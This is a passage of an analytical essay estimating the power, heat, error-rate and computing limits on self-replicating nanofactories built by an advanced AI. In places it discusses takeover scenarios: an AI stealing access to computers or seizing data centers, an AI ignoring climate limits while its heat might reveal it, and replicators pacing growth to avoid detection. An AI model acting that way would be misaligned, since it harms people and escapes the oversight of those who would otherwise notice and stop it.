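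On Phoenix's figures, growing from half a million tonnes of factories to a million takes 2.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. If the doubling takes 9 to 12 hours, it needs an average of 5.8 to 7.7 terawatts. The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is an average of 3.6 terawatts, so this doubling would need 1.6 to 2.1 times the electricity the world uses in the same hours.

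The table shows how much this depends on the energy required for manufacturing. The last column is the average power needed to build half a million tonnes in 9 to 12 hours.

| Energy cost | Kilowatt-hours per kg | Built per day with 1 gigawatt | Power for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible steps, 10⁵ J/kg | 0.03 | 860,000 tonnes | 1.2–1.5 gigawatts |
| Drexler's ordinary methods, 10⁸ J/kg | 28 | 860 tonnes | 1.2–1.5 terawatts |
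| Phoenix's factory, 5 × 10⁸ J/kg | 140 | 170 tonnes | 5.8–7.7 terawatts |
| Sound-powered fabricator, 10¹⁰ J/kg | 2,800 | 9 tonnes | 120–150 terawatts |

A single large power station would be enough if the factories could work almost reversibly. Any of the other methods would need a large share of the world's electricity, or more than all of it.

The total energy is less of a problem than how quickly it is needed. Using Phoenix's energy figure, building all million tonnes would take about 140 terawatt-hours, which the world generates in a day and a half. But half of that has to arrive during the last doubling, and power generation can't expand nearly that fast. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation grew by a record 636 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 73 gigawatts of average power. The last doubling would need 80 to 106 times that power. Burning natural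 gas for the electricity would not help much. It would take about 20 kilograms of gas for each kilogram of factory, so the last doubling would use more than twice the gas the world produces in half a day.

Once the factories use all the power available, their growth is no longer exponential. If the supply is fixed at P watts and each kilogram takes e joules to make, they can add at most P/e kilograms per second, however many of them there are. A project with one gigawatt could run 5,000 factories, weighing 47 tonnes in total. Starting from one factory and doubling every 9 to 12 hours, it would reach that number in five or six days. After that, it could add about 170 tonnes a day, or about 100 at the higher figure of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At 170 tonnes a day, it would take 16 years to reach a million tonnes.

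A project with one percent of the world's electricity, or 36 gigawatts, could add 6,300 tonnes a day and reach a million tonnes in about five months. Doubling from 10,000 tonnes would take less than two days, but doubling from 500,000 would take 80. One percent of the world's liquefied petroleum gas happens to support almost the same daily growth, so a project that relied on existing industry would run short of power and feedstock at about the same time.

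In the exchange with selenite0, Phoenix wrote that anyone who built thousands of nanofactories would need a new source of power, and proposed solar collectors that the factories would make themselves.

### Factories that build their own power supply

If the factories make solar collectors, their power supply can grow exponentially too. The pace then depends on the collectors' energy payback time. For a collector that weighs m kilograms per square metre, costs e joules per kilogram and delivers an average of w watts per square metre, this is

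t = m × e / w.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* describes a plastic film that weighs 0.1 kilograms and produces 40 watts per square metre. At Phoenix's figure for energy use per kilogram, making the film would take 5 × 10⁷ joules per square metre, which it would generate in about two weeks. This is a rough calculation that combines two unbuilt designs. It assumes that the film takes as much energy per kilogram to make as the factory does, and it leaves out wiring, batteries and the work of laying the film. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

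| Assumption | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Film of 0.1 kg/m², 5 × 10⁸ J/kg, 40 W/m² | 14 days |
| Film ten times lighter | 1.4 days |
| Film built at Drexler's 10⁸ J/kg | 3 days |
| Film made by conventional industry, 4 × 10⁷ J/kg | 1.2 days |
| Half as much power per square metre | 29 days |
| Collector as heavy as a glass panel, 10 kg/m² | 4 years |
| Film built at 10¹⁰ J/kg | 9 months |

Most of the conventional film is ordinary plastic, which chemical plants can make with about a twelfth of the energy that Phoenix's factory would use. A sensible project would therefore make the bulk of its collectors with conventional machinery and use nanofactories only for parts that need atomic precision, but it would then have to build the conventional machinery as well.

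Phoenix's own collector uses a lens to concentrate sunlight onto a diamond device that turns heat into electricity. Phoenix estimates that it would collect as much energy as it took to build in "only a few days". The estimate assumes about 50 percent efficiency in a desert, which would yield nearly 100 watts per square metre. At that output, the collector could recover its energy in three days only if it weighed no more than about 50 grams per square metre, less than office paper of the same area. Phoenix suggests filling the lens with water, which the factory would not have to make, but does not give a mass for the rest of the collector.

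Storing power and sending it long distances add considerably to the payback time. In Binder's calculation for conventional manufacturing, wiring and converters raise it from 1.2 days to 1.7, and enough storage to run through the night raises it to 4.3. Sending the power 1,000 kilometres brings it to about ten days, and 3,000 kilometres to about four weeks. Even the design with a payback time of 1.7 days would take at least about nine days to double, because the smelters, workshops and vehicles that produce it would have to multiply too. Nanofactories might replace some of that equipment, but nobody has worked out how much.

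If the one-gigawatt project used all its power to make film with a two-week payback time, and each piece began working at once, its power supply would double about every ten days. It would reach seven terawatts, enough for the last doubling to a million tonnes, in a little over four months, or in less than two weeks with the lighter film. Growth limited by solar power would therefore take far longer than the 9 to 12 hours the factories might manage, but much less time than growth on a fixed supply.

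The factories would spend most of that time making collectors. Seven terawatts would take 175,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Florida. The film would weigh about 17 million tonnes, 17 times as much as the factories it was meant to power. Iodine could also run short, because Binder's film and its supporting equipment would need about 600,000 tonnes of it for seven terawatts, nearly 20 years of current world production. A collector made only of carbon and hydrogen would avoid that shortage, though nobody has designed one in comparable detail.

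Sunlight would eventually limit growth. Binder's film could deliver about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. The airborne replicators that Freitas imagined blacking out the sky would run into the same limit. Once they block the sunlight, new machines only shade the others, an effect Freitas calls the "opacity brake". Their total mass then grows at a constant rate of about 140,000 tonnes per second, and using up the remaining carbon takes another 72 days.

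### How much heat can the planet shed?

A million tonnes of Phoenix's factories running at full power would draw about 21 terawatts. Humanity already uses about that much energy in all its forms. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that the resulting heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. For small amounts of waste heat, their model gives a warming of about

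ΔT = T × Q / (S × (1 − A)),

where T is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (about 0.3). One degree of warming takes about 1,700 terawatts. The million tonnes of factories would warm the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree.

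Continued doubling would soon change that. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas suggests 10¹⁵ watts, or 1,000 terawatts, as a "fairly liberal" limit on the heat that all human machinery could release without serious damage to the climate. Phoenix's factories would reach that limit at about 47 million tonnes, less than six doublings beyond a million. Those doublings would take two to three days if power and feedstock were unlimited. Freitas adds that people might insist on keeping the total near 10¹³ watts, the level of the 1990s. The factories would pass that lower limit before they reached half a million tonnes. Neither limit would restrain an AI that did not care about the climate, though the heat might reveal its activity.

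Balbi and Lingam point out that solar power can also heat the planet, because collectors absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflects 30 percent of sunlight, and a panel reflects 10 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity, the planet absorbs one extra watt for every watt of electricity. The effect would be smaller on darker ground.

Freitas worked out the heat balance for a much larger project, in which free-living replicators convert the whole biosphere into copies of themselves. The Earth loses heat by radiation, which increases with the fourth power of its temperature. If the final doubling releases energy E, and the surface may not get hotter than T, that doubling must last at least

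t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P).

R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and P is the sunlight that already warms the surface. The bracket is the heat the planet can radiate beyond what it receives from the Sun. Without replicators, the model's surface temperature is 281 kelvin.

| Warming allowed | At 0.1 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 100 MJ/kg |
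|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees (285 K) | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 19 degrees (300 K) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 39 degrees (320 K) | 1 hour | 5 days | 6 weeks |
| 92 degrees (373 K, where water boils) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Freitas considered 100 megajoules per kilogram the most likely figure for machines able to digest all kinds of living matter, and four degrees close to the smallest warming that climate monitoring would immediately detect. He used these figures for his best-known estimate, that replicators trying to stay below that threshold would need about 20 months. He noted that a more realistic value for how well the Earth radiates heat would lengthen the times by about 40 percent. Balbi and Lingam's model closely agrees with that correction, since the heat that causes four degrees of warming in his model causes 5.6 degrees in theirs.

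On the other hand, the times in the table are several times too long if the energy cost applies only to finished machines, as Drexler's figure does. The table applies the full cost to all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, although Freitas estimates elsewhere that only the carbon, about 23 percent of it, could become machines.

Freitas also considered replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds, with the planet allowed to warm to 300 kelvin. They would reach the heat limit at 50 million tonnes, only 0.001 percent of the mass of living things. Each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

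Soon after the paper appeared, the programmer Hal Finney criticized its energy figure in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He pointed out that Drexler's 100 megajoules applied to systems not designed to save energy, whereas replicators that had to hide their heat would be. Plants already need only 38 megajoules. At 10 megajoules, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. Finney also thought the 20-month scenario absurd, because people would notice cities vanishing long before a temperature rise of four degrees.

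These are strong objections to the timetable, but they don't remove the heat limit. Finney then claimed that at 0.1 megajoules the process could be over in minutes, citing a 76-second figure from the same paper. That figure comes from a calculation that ignores heat and assumes each machine copies itself in one second. With heat included, the final doubling alone takes 17 minutes, even if the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water.

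Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that replicators could spread about ten times faster by turning only a tenth of the living matter around them into copies and storing the rest undigested. He also suggested that they could move heat from the leading edge to areas they had already consumed, or switch to chemistry that works at higher temperatures as they warmed up. The first suggestion shows that destroying life might take much less energy than rebuilding it as machines. It does not help a project to build factories, since every kilogram of factory has to be built.

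Moving heat around matters more for such a project. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would warm the oceans by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly through them. He set this aside because replicators on leaves and soil could not get their heat into deep water. Factories on a coast could pump seawater for cooling. They would need about 170,000 cubic metres per second, not far below the flow of the Amazon, if the last doubling ran at seven terawatts and the water warmed by ten degrees. Alternatively, the project could scatter its factories among their solar collectors. The heat would then average 40 watts per square metre, much less than the sunlight on the same ground. But the project would have to deliver feedstock to some 50 million factories spread over an area the size of Florida.

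## Would copying errors and radiation damage stop the growth?

Phoenix's factory would place about 2 × 10²⁶ atoms in each product cycle. A fault that happened once in a trillion operations would happen 200 trillion times per cycle, so the factory has to keep running despite them. A fabricator can put an atom in the wrong place, radiation or heat can break a working part, and a defective machine can build the same defect into its copies. Misplaced atoms and broken parts waste material and time. A defect that passes to the copies could do more harm, because it would multiply as fast as the factories do.

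### How accurately could a fabricator place atoms?

An arm at room temperature never holds quite still. If it resists sideways pushes with a stiffness kₛ, heat makes its tip wander by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT / kₛ),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Freitas takes 10 newtons per metre as typical for diamondoid parts of nanometre size, which gives about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature and 0.01 at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the tip is nearly always close to its target. But a fabricator may have to hit more than a billion targets to make one block.

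The chance that the tip misses by a large distance falls steeply as stiffness rises. If a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres along one direction, that happens about once in a million placements at a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, and about four times in a trillion at 20. Designers can't stiffen everything, though, because the reactive molecule at the end of the tool bends too. Freitas and Merkle also point out that an arm becomes less stiff as it shrinks, which limits how small an accurate fabricator can be.

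According to Freitas, Drexler calculated that a stiff arm of about four million atoms would react with the wrong end of a carbon–carbon double bond only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Nobody has measured such a rate. Even with a working arm that made a million attempts per second, an experimenter would wait an average of about 32 years to see one error.

A small replicator could manage with a much less accurate arm. Merkle's assembler, which destroys itself after making two copies, multiplies only if more than half of the copies work. If a machine has N atoms, and any misplaced atom ruins it, the error rate per atom must be below

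ε = 0.69 / N.

For Merkle's half a billion atoms, that is about 1.4 errors per billion placements. Phoenix likewise concludes that the error rate must be close to one in a billion, or lower. Freitas and Merkle want even the earliest systems to copy themselves successfully at least 99 percent of the time, which would require an error rate of about one in 50 billion. Drexler's calculated rate is 20,000 times lower.

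Failed copies slow the growth only modestly if the parent keeps working after each attempt. When a share p of the copies work, the population grows by a factor of 1 + p per cycle. Growing to a ten-kilogram factory takes 58 cycles if every copy works, about 58.4 if 99 percent do, 63 if 90 percent do, and 99 if only half do. This assumes that something removes the failed copies before they interfere with the working ones.

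Some mistakes are also easy to fix. If a molecule fails to react, the arm can try again. It doesn't need a sensor to do this, because it can repeat every attempt several times, provided that a repeat does no harm where the reaction has already worked. If each attempt has a one percent chance of failure, six attempts reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in a trillion. Repetition does not help when a molecule has bonded in the wrong place, or when the tool is carrying the wrong molecule. Freitas and Merkle expect wrong molecules to be the first problem as their fabricator design grows, because a larger machine has to take in more feedstock without a mistake.

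### Radiation damage and the cost of spares

Drexler considered background radiation the main cause of damage that designers would find hard to reduce. He estimated that it would disable up to 3 percent of machinery per cubic micron per year, assuming no shielding and that a single hit disables a machine. The estimate excludes wear because the first atom to come loose already counts as a failure.

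Phoenix adopts the 3 percent figure. The chance that a volume of V cubic microns survives for t years without a hit is then

0.97^(V × t).

A fabricator fills 1/125 of a cubic micron, so it has a 0.024 percent chance of failing in a year and a 98 percent chance of lasting a century. A cube of machinery five microns wide, with no spares, has a 98 percent chance of failing within the first year.

Radiation would do little harm to a project at the start. A single fabricator has about a 1 in 12 million chance of taking a disabling hit during the three hours it needs to make a copy, and the laboratory could shield it heavily. Freitas and Merkle's design discards the whole machine after any error. They note that this stops working as machines get larger, because a hit becomes almost certain. In a full factory, roughly ten billion fabricators would fail in every product cycle.

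Phoenix deals with this by using nine units to do the work of eight. Nine fabricators supply a crane that needs eight blocks, nine of these groups supply the next crane, and so on. A group fails only if it loses two of its nine units. Nine units form 36 pairs, so if each has a small chance q of failing, the group's chance is about

36q².

A few levels of spares are enough because squaring a small number makes it far smaller. The table applies Phoenix's method to one year of operation.

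| Unit | Chance that one fails in a year | Number the factory needs | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricator | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Group making 0.4-micron blocks | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Group making 0.8-micron blocks | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 370,000 |
| Group making 1.6-micron blocks | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Group making 3.2-micron blocks | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 10⁻²¹ |

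Three levels would be enough if the estimate of radiation damage is right. But if fabricators failed twice as often as estimated, a factory with three levels would have a 7 percent chance of breaking down within a year. Phoenix chose four levels, which would keep the risk to about one in 100,000 even if fabricators failed ten times as often as estimated. Each level adds an eighth to the number of fabricators, so four levels add about 60 percent to the fabricator mass (1.125⁴ is 1.60). Without the spares, the factory would weigh about 7 kilograms instead of 9.4.

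During rapid growth, a factory doesn't need to last a year. Two levels of spares would add 27 percent to the fabricator mass and reduce the chance of a breakdown over a single day to about 0.002 percent. An AI that wanted to grow quickly could therefore build factories that would soon fail.

Replacing failed blocks takes longer than just making the spares. The factory shuts down a damaged fabricator and leaves its faulty block in place, and a neighbour builds a replacement. In most products, a hollow block could fill the gap quickly, but a nanofactory may contain few blocks it can do without, so Phoenix's three or four cycles per copy include an extra one. That cycle lengthens copying by a third to a half, the largest effect of radiation on the growth rate.

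The factory also has to find the faulty blocks. Checking every block by touch would involve 8.6 × 10¹⁷ faces, with a total area of 34,000 square metres. Phoenix prefers to check larger blocks, because each round of joining halves the area and divides the number of faces by eight. The factory would also detect some bad blocks when they didn't fit.

### Where the calculation is fragile

The spares have to cover misplaced atoms as well as radiation damage. Phoenix expects misplaced atoms to be the rarer problem, but Drexler's figure of one error in 10¹⁵ implies about 2 × 10¹¹ errors in each product cycle, some 17 times the number of failures from radiation. If each error permanently disabled a fabricator, a factory with four levels of spares would have roughly a 10 percent chance of breaking down in a year of nonstop work. Many misplaced atoms might be harmless, and a factory could discard bad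 blocks and keep the fabricators that made them, but the margin is still much thinner than the radiation table suggests.

Everything above the fourth level works without spares, so losing any one of the 1.8 × 10¹³ production modules would stop the factory. To keep the yearly risk below Phoenix's target of 3 percent, a module's chance of failing from any cause, including a jammed crane or a broken power shaft, must be less than about two in 10¹⁵ per year. Testing modules one at a time could not confirm a rate that low. Phoenix allows for further spares higher up if modules prove less reliable. One more level of spares would relax the requirement to about a one in 50 million chance of failure per year.

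The formula 36q² also treats failures as independent, but one particle can damage several neighbours. Gamma rays and fast electrons leave scattered points of damage, while alpha particles leave dense tracks. Phoenix assumes that moderate shielding will stop most of the particles that make dense tracks. If one hit in a hundred still disabled two fabricators in the same group of nine, the smallest groups would fail about ten times as often. A factory with three levels of spares would then almost certainly break down within a year, but one with four would hardly be affected. This is a good reason to spread spares over several levels. Phoenix calculates that having five spares for every eight fabricators at the lowest level instead would add about the same mass, 63 percent, but one dense track could then stop the whole factory.

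The 3 percent figure needs an experimental check. Phoenix called the effects of radiation on diamondoid machines "still-unknown". Physicists use diamond in particle detectors because it withstands radiation unusually well. But a detector can keep working with many atoms out of place, and a sliding part a few atoms wide might not.

*Neutrons and nanotech* (Yudkowsky, 2001) suggests that treating every radiation hit as fatal may be too pessimistic, because designers could shape molecules to tolerate hits. But Yudkowsky was less sure that a damaged machine would simply stop, because it might keep running and make distorted parts. For this reason, he suspected that the first assembler would need a hundred trained engineers at the controls. A reply, *Re: Neutrons and nanotech*, attributes the toughness of living things mainly to duplicate parts and constant recycling, and adds that yeast devotes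 about 100 of its roughly 4,000 proteins to repairing DNA. Phoenix's factory has duplicate parts but makes no repairs.

### Why the instructions need not decay

A living thing hands on its instructions by copying them, and its descendants copy the copies. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that this limits how long the instructions can be. Suppose a molecule has L units, each copied wrongly with probability μ, and that intact molecules leave s times as many offspring as damaged ones. A share (1 − μ)^L of an intact molecule's copies are perfect. The intact version survives only if s(1 − μ)^L is greater than one, which for small error rates means

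L < ln s / μ.

Beyond this error threshold, damaged copies appear faster than selection can remove them, and the information is lost. At an error rate of 1 percent, the maximum length is about 100 units, according to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*. This makes the origin of life puzzling. Enzymes that correct copying errors would raise the limit, but the shortest known instructions for making them are much longer than 100 units, according to *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025). Theorists have proposed ways around this, but none had worked in an experiment by 2025.

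Modern cells copy far more accurately. *Viruses in astrobiology* gives error rates of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ per unit for bacteria, compared with 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for viruses that store their genes in RNA. Even bacterial accuracy would not be enough for a nanofactory, because each copy of its 100-gigabyte description (8 × 10¹¹ bits) would contain 80 to 800 new errors.

Digital files avoid this easily. If a machine keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and only about one file in 400,000 would contain an error. The machine can also compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit, and reject a file whose checksum doesn't match the original's. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a replicator could be designed to build nothing if its file failed this test. *To evolve or not to evolve* recommends error-correcting codes to prevent self-copying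 machines in space from evolving.

The fabricators in Phoenix's factory follow instructions broadcast from a central file and never copy the file themselves. Even if ten billion fabricators in one factory are broken, the next factory does not inherit their faults, because its parts are built from the same intact file. Eigen's threshold therefore does not apply. However, a mistake in the central file would reach every module at once and put the same flaw in every block of that type.

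### Defects that bypass the instructions

A machine can also inherit a fault from the tools that built it. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, although the blueprint never changes. Yudkowsky compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that these defects would lead to little evolution. He imagines one that lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The faster variety would need about a hundred million doublings to become twice as common relative to the rest, while growth from one fabricator to a million tonnes of factories takes only about 85 doublings. A reader replied that a single defect could be enough if it disabled the mechanism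 that makes a machine stop copying. That is a serious danger for a free-living replicator, but not for a factory that runs on broadcast instructions.

Harmful defects matter more than useful ones for the growth of a computing industry. Suppose each copying step has a probability u of introducing a hidden defect that later copies inherit. After 85 generations, the share of lineages without such a defect is (1 − u)⁸⁵, which is 92 percent if u is 0.1 percent, 43 percent if u is 1 percent, and about 1 percent if u is 5 percent. With so few generations, this gradual buildup would be tolerable unless hidden defects were fairly common. When a defect arises matters more, because all the descendants of the first fabricator would inherit any defect in it.

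Conventional machine tools have a related problem with calibration. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) describes the difficulty of calibrating an instrument when the reference standard needs calibrating too. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes parts for another lathe, which may be slightly worse. Atomically precise machines have an advantage because atoms in diamond have the same spacing in every copy. Phoenix's arms would move in fixed steps, with pins dropping into evenly spaced holes, so small deviations would not add up from one generation to the next. Temperature makes little difference. One degree of warming expands a 200-nanometre block by about 0.00024 nanometres, a hundredth of the ordinary jitter.

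Faults in the machinery that checks for faults are harder to rule out. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem for computers in the 1950s. If three components are each wrong 1 percent of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. But the component that counts the votes is also wrong 1 percent of the time, which cancels the gain. Von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and using many vote-counters, each taking a small sample of the bundle. A few wrong wires do no harm, and the chance that most of the bundle is wrong falls rapidly as the bundle grows. His method works if the components fail independently and each is wrong less than about 1 percent of the time.

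Copies of one fabricator might not fail independently. If a tool tip tends to degrade in the same way after a billion uses, every fabricator of the same age will start making the same bad part at about the same time, and the spares will have the same weakness. Comparing their outputs and accepting the majority result would then let the error through. Measuring finished parts would catch most such faults, and inspection would be easiest at the beginning, since ten doublings produce only about a thousand machines. But the measuring instruments would have to be made independently of the fabricators, because a gauge they built might have the same defect.

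## How much computing power would the new hardware add?

Once a nanofactory switches to making processors, their mass matters surprisingly little. A running computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the available power and cooling determine how much hardware can run at once. The total computing is

C = P × η,

where C is the number of operations per second, P is the power in watts, and η is the number of operations the hardware performs per joule.

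### A little hardware uses a lot of power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, a hundred times as much computing would need about 5.5 terawatts. The IEA puts data centers at 1.5 percent of world electricity demand, so a hundredfold increase would take one and a half times the electricity the world uses now.

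Even a small mass of molecular processors would reach the limits of the power supply. Phoenix cites Drexler's paper design for a 32-bit processor 400 nanometres on a side, which would draw 60 nanowatts at a billion cycles per second. A solid cubic centimetre of these would draw nearly a megawatt. If they were as dense as diamond, the four kilograms that Phoenix's factory makes in one product cycle would draw about a gigawatt, and in two seconds they would use as much energy as it took to build them. Nobody could cool them in a solid block. If they were spread out until they gave off no more heat per cubic metre than Phoenix's factory does, they would fill about 2,500 cubic metres, the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

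A ten-kilogram factory could thus make more processors in three hours than a large power station could power. A project would need the later doublings, from ten kilograms to a million tonnes, mostly to make solar collectors and cooling equipment.

Yudkowsky guessed that the uploads in his scenario would run on a cubic metre of nanocomputers using a megawatt of power. A megawatt would run only about one cubic centimetre of Drexler's processors, which leaves plenty of room for memory, wiring and cooling. At Drexler's figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, those processors would execute 10²² instructions per second. That would be enough to run a million uploaded minds at human speed if each needed 10¹⁶ instructions per second, though estimates of what a mind needs differ by several powers of ten.

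### How much more could each joule do?

According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its current Rubin AI processors can perform up to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, a coarse format that AI models can tolerate. This peak rate equals 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, but real workloads achieve less.

Drexler's figure is about 700 times higher, so a hundredfold increase in computing would need about 8 gigawatts instead of 5.5 terawatts. The comparison is loose. A 32-bit instruction can do more work than a 4-bit operation, and NVIDIA's figure covers a whole site, while Drexler's 60 nanowatts covers only a processor.

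Ordinary chips have already closed much of the gap that Phoenix described in 2003. The fastest computer at the time, Japan's Earth Simulator, drew 13 megawatts. Assuming that computing power rises in proportion to clock speed and transistor count, Phoenix estimated that a nanocomputer could match it on two watts, making it about six million times as efficient. The Earth Simulator could perform about 41 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. One Rubin processor performs 33 trillion and accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of the site's power. At this precision, the nanocomputer's calculated efficiency is now only about 1,500 times that of ordinary chips.

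Much larger gains would require reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, so a machine can in principle reuse most of its energy. Erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, argues that no technology that keeps erasing bits can ever be much better than the best transistors. Frank knows of no physical law that limits how efficient reversible computing could become, but says that engineers find it very hard to do anything useful this way without producing a lot of heat.

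Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, calculate that friction in a small molecular logic mechanism would release roughly 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per operation at 100 million operations per second. For a whole computer to use that little energy per operation, its logic would have to be reversible and the rest of the machine would have to avoid other losses. Friction rises in proportion to speed, so such hardware would be better suited to running many copies of an AI than to running one copy very fast.

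*Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (Seet, Ouldridge and Doye, 2022) cites an estimate that a standard transistor needs at least 100 times the thermal energy to switch, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The table compares these figures with Rubin, assuming that one 4-bit operation takes 1,000 logic steps and that moving data takes no energy.

| Type of logic | Heat per step | Gain over Rubin |
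|---|---|---|
| Transistors at their estimated limit | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 170 times |
| Any logic that erases one bit per step | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 25,000 times |
| Reversible molecular logic (friction only) | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ J | 3 billion times |

The last row is the least certain. Seet and colleagues point out that earlier mechanical designs have parts that repeatedly start and stop, and that any energy of motion the machine fails to recover becomes heat. In Merkle and colleagues' example, the moving parts would carry about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at top speed, roughly 700,000 times the friction loss. If the machine failed to recover a thousandth of this on each operation, it would lose about 700 times as much energy as it does to friction, though still far less than the energy needed to erase a bit. But all these figures come from calculations and simulations, and according to Seet and colleagues, chemists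 cannot yet make molecular mechanical logic efficiently.

### What would an AI do with more computing?

An AI could use more hardware to train larger models, run more copies of itself, or do more experiments on how to improve its software. The value of those experiments depends on whether clever thinking can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as

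F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the computing available for research, L is the amount of skilled labor, human or AI, and γ sets the weight of each. The important number is σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above one, enough labor can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below one, the shortage eventually stops extra labor from helping.

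Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using total research computing, they got 2.58. But a realistic experiment needs more computing as models grow, so they also made an estimate using the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

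To see what this means for new hardware, suppose that AI multiplies research labor by 1,000 and that γ is one half.

| Value of σ | Research effort on the same hardware | Research effort on 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0 | no increase | 1,000 times |

In the first case, a thousand times more hardware only triples what the AI could do without it. In the last, the AI can't speed up its research at all until it gets more hardware. The evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

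The second answer also implies that an AI with new factories could run no more full-size experiments than before if it used all its new hardware to train and test models a thousand times larger. It would have to keep its models smaller to run more experiments.

Copies of an AI may also be held back by work they can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more research from each unit of computing and reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. More hardware mainly helps with the first. A superintelligence would presumably have few tasks left that only humans could do, but it might still be short of computing for experiments, a possibility the paper doesn't model.

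More research effort may not produce faster progress, because the easier discoveries come first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without additional hardware or people only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though the figure has been rising. Below the threshold, progress on fixed hardware gradually slows, which makes additional computing more valuable.

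Returns could also be very poor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal step in performance takes many times more computing than the last. If every step took ten times as much, a hundredfold increase would yield two steps, and even the 700-fold gain from Drexler's processors would yield fewer than three. Yudkowsky argues that returns would be much better. In his view, human evolution did not need exponentially more effort to produce large gains in intelligence, and an AI could improve its own basic workings in a way people never could.

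### Gains from software and existing machines

In the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky describes, the AI first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". It develops molecular manufacturing only when these gains start to run out, and then uses it to make faster processors.

An AI that started on a single 100-megawatt site would have less than a five-hundredth of the power that data centers use worldwide. If it could take control of the rest, and if the rest were equally suited to AI, it could expand several hundredfold without making new chips. In practice, many data centers do not have AI chips, and data center owners would probably notice an AI taking over their hardware.

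Software has also improved about as much in seven years as Drexler's processors would improve on Rubin. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and hardware. A superintelligence might find further savings much faster than people have. But Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on a growing supply of computing, so the past rate may not continue on fixed hardware.

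If software gains are large and quick, the new hardware would only add to the power of an AI that was already superintelligent. If the gains soon run out, more hardware would matter a great deal, but the AI might never become capable enough to design the factory to make it.

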